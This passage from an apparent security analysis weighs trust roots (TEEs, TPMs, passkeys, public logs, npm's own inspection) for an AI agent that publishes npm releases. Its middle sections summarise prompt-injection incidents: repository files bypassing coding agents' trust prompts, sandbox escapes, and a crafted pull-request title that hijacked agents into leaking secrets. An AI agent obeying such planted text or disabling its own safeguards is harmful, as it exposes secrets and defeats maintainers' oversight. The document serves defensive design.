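| Channel | One laptop | Separate phone | Cloud TEE owned by its operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the agent's key | The laptop's administrator | The laptop's administrator | The operator, after a successful physical attack |
| Evidence about the machine | Its TPM, though an administrator may change programs after they load | The same | The operator, after a successful physical attack |
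| Description of the release | The laptop's administrator | npm, if it contacts the phone directly; otherwise the laptop's administrator | The operator, if the server writes it |
| Approval gesture | The maintainer | The maintainer | The maintainer, if npm requires her approval |
| New log entries | The laptop's administrator | The laptop's administrator | The operator, after a successful physical attack, or without one if the log is outside the TEE |

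#### The identity provider

A compromised identity provider can affect all three arrangements. In Ganesan's design, a service may let the company's identity provider apply its policies, but the service still checks the signatures itself. An attacker who controlled the provider might loosen the rules for many agents at once but couldn't forge an agent's signature. If the provider also manages employees' passkeys, the attacker might register a new approver instead of forging a signature. npm should therefore find out who can change the approver's key, as well as who holds it now.

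#### Safeguards inside the agent

Some safeguards can fail for the same reason as the agent they are supposed to control. Ganesan lists exploits from 2025 and 2026 in which files in a code repository bypassed coding agents' trust prompts, and attackers escaped the sandboxes that limited where agents could write. These safeguards ran inside the agent, so content that misled the agent could also disable them.

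In another incident on the list, a crafted pull-request title hijacked several coding agents running in automated build systems, and the agents leaked secrets through the code-hosting service itself. This is a reason to be cautious about using a second AI agent to review the first one's work, since a malicious bug report that both read may mislead both. A reviewer that sees only the finished code change would be more independent, though the change could still contain text written to influence the reviewer.

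### Which checks add a new root of trust

A root of trust is a component or organisation that a check relies on but can't verify. An additional check is most useful when it has a new root that the adversary doesn't control.

| Added check | New root of trust | Who could still defeat it along with the original attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Another signature or log from the same server | None | Whoever controls the server |
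| A virtual TPM inside the confidential VM | None; the same TEE protects it | Anyone who breaks that TEE |
| A TPM certified by the cloud provider | The cloud provider | A dishonest provider |
| An owner's certificate for the chip | The machine's owner | A dishonest owner |
| A GPU's attestation report | The GPU maker, for the GPU only | Someone who forges the processor report that links the two |
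| A receipt from a public log | The log's operator, for when an entry existed | Whoever wrote a false entry |
| Tests of the model's answers | The auditor | A provider that substitutes another model only occasionally |
| A device-bound passkey on the maintainer's phone | The phone's maker and the maintainer | Someone who breaks the TEE and misleads her |
| npm's own inspection of the archive | npm | Someone who breaks the TEE and hides malicious code that npm misses |

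A virtual TPM running inside the confidential VM is protected from the host. But it relies on the same chip as the VM's attestation report, so its quote isn't independent confirmation that the chip is sound.

*Proof of Cloud* gets its second root from the cloud provider's certificate for the TPM. When the operator controls the whole server, the design also checks the integrity of the hypervisor. The design offers little protection against the provider, because the provider both certifies the TPM and controls the building.

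The owner's certificate in TEE Anchor has the same limit. Sakurai assumes the attacker can't physically reach the machines of the organisation that signs the certificates. If npm accepted certificates from an operator it distrusted, that operator could approve its own compromised server.

AMD already has a more restricted version of this idea. It keeps a secret for each registered cloud provider and uses it to derive signing keys for that provider's machines. A report signed with one of these keys shows which provider the machine belongs to. npm therefore learns more about who is responsible for the machine, but AMD supplies both the key and the chip, so npm still has to trust AMD for both.

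Sakurai correctly objects that using a TPM adds another component to attack, but this matters mainly if npm accepts the TPM's evidence as a substitute for the TEE's. If npm requires both, it still has the TEE's evidence when the TPM is compromised. The extra component can still cause failures and delays, and may lead npm to trust the result more than it should.

Using different suppliers doesn't guarantee independence. An operator could run the same agent on an Intel server and an AMD server and ask npm to accept a release only if both agreed. A flaw in one company's chip would then affect only one server, but a bug in the agent's code, or a wrong reference value from its developer, would affect both.

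npm can test a set of checks by choosing one adversary at a time and ignoring all the evidence that adversary could falsify. For a dishonest operator who owns the server, this removes the attestation report, the agent's signature and the log. npm is left with the maintainer's approval on her phone and its own inspection of the archive, so it should accept the release only if those would be enough without attestation.

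Someone who writes a malicious bug report doesn't need to falsify any evidence. None of the hardware checks tests whether the agent should have followed the report's instructions, so they all pass, and adding another hardware check would not change the result.
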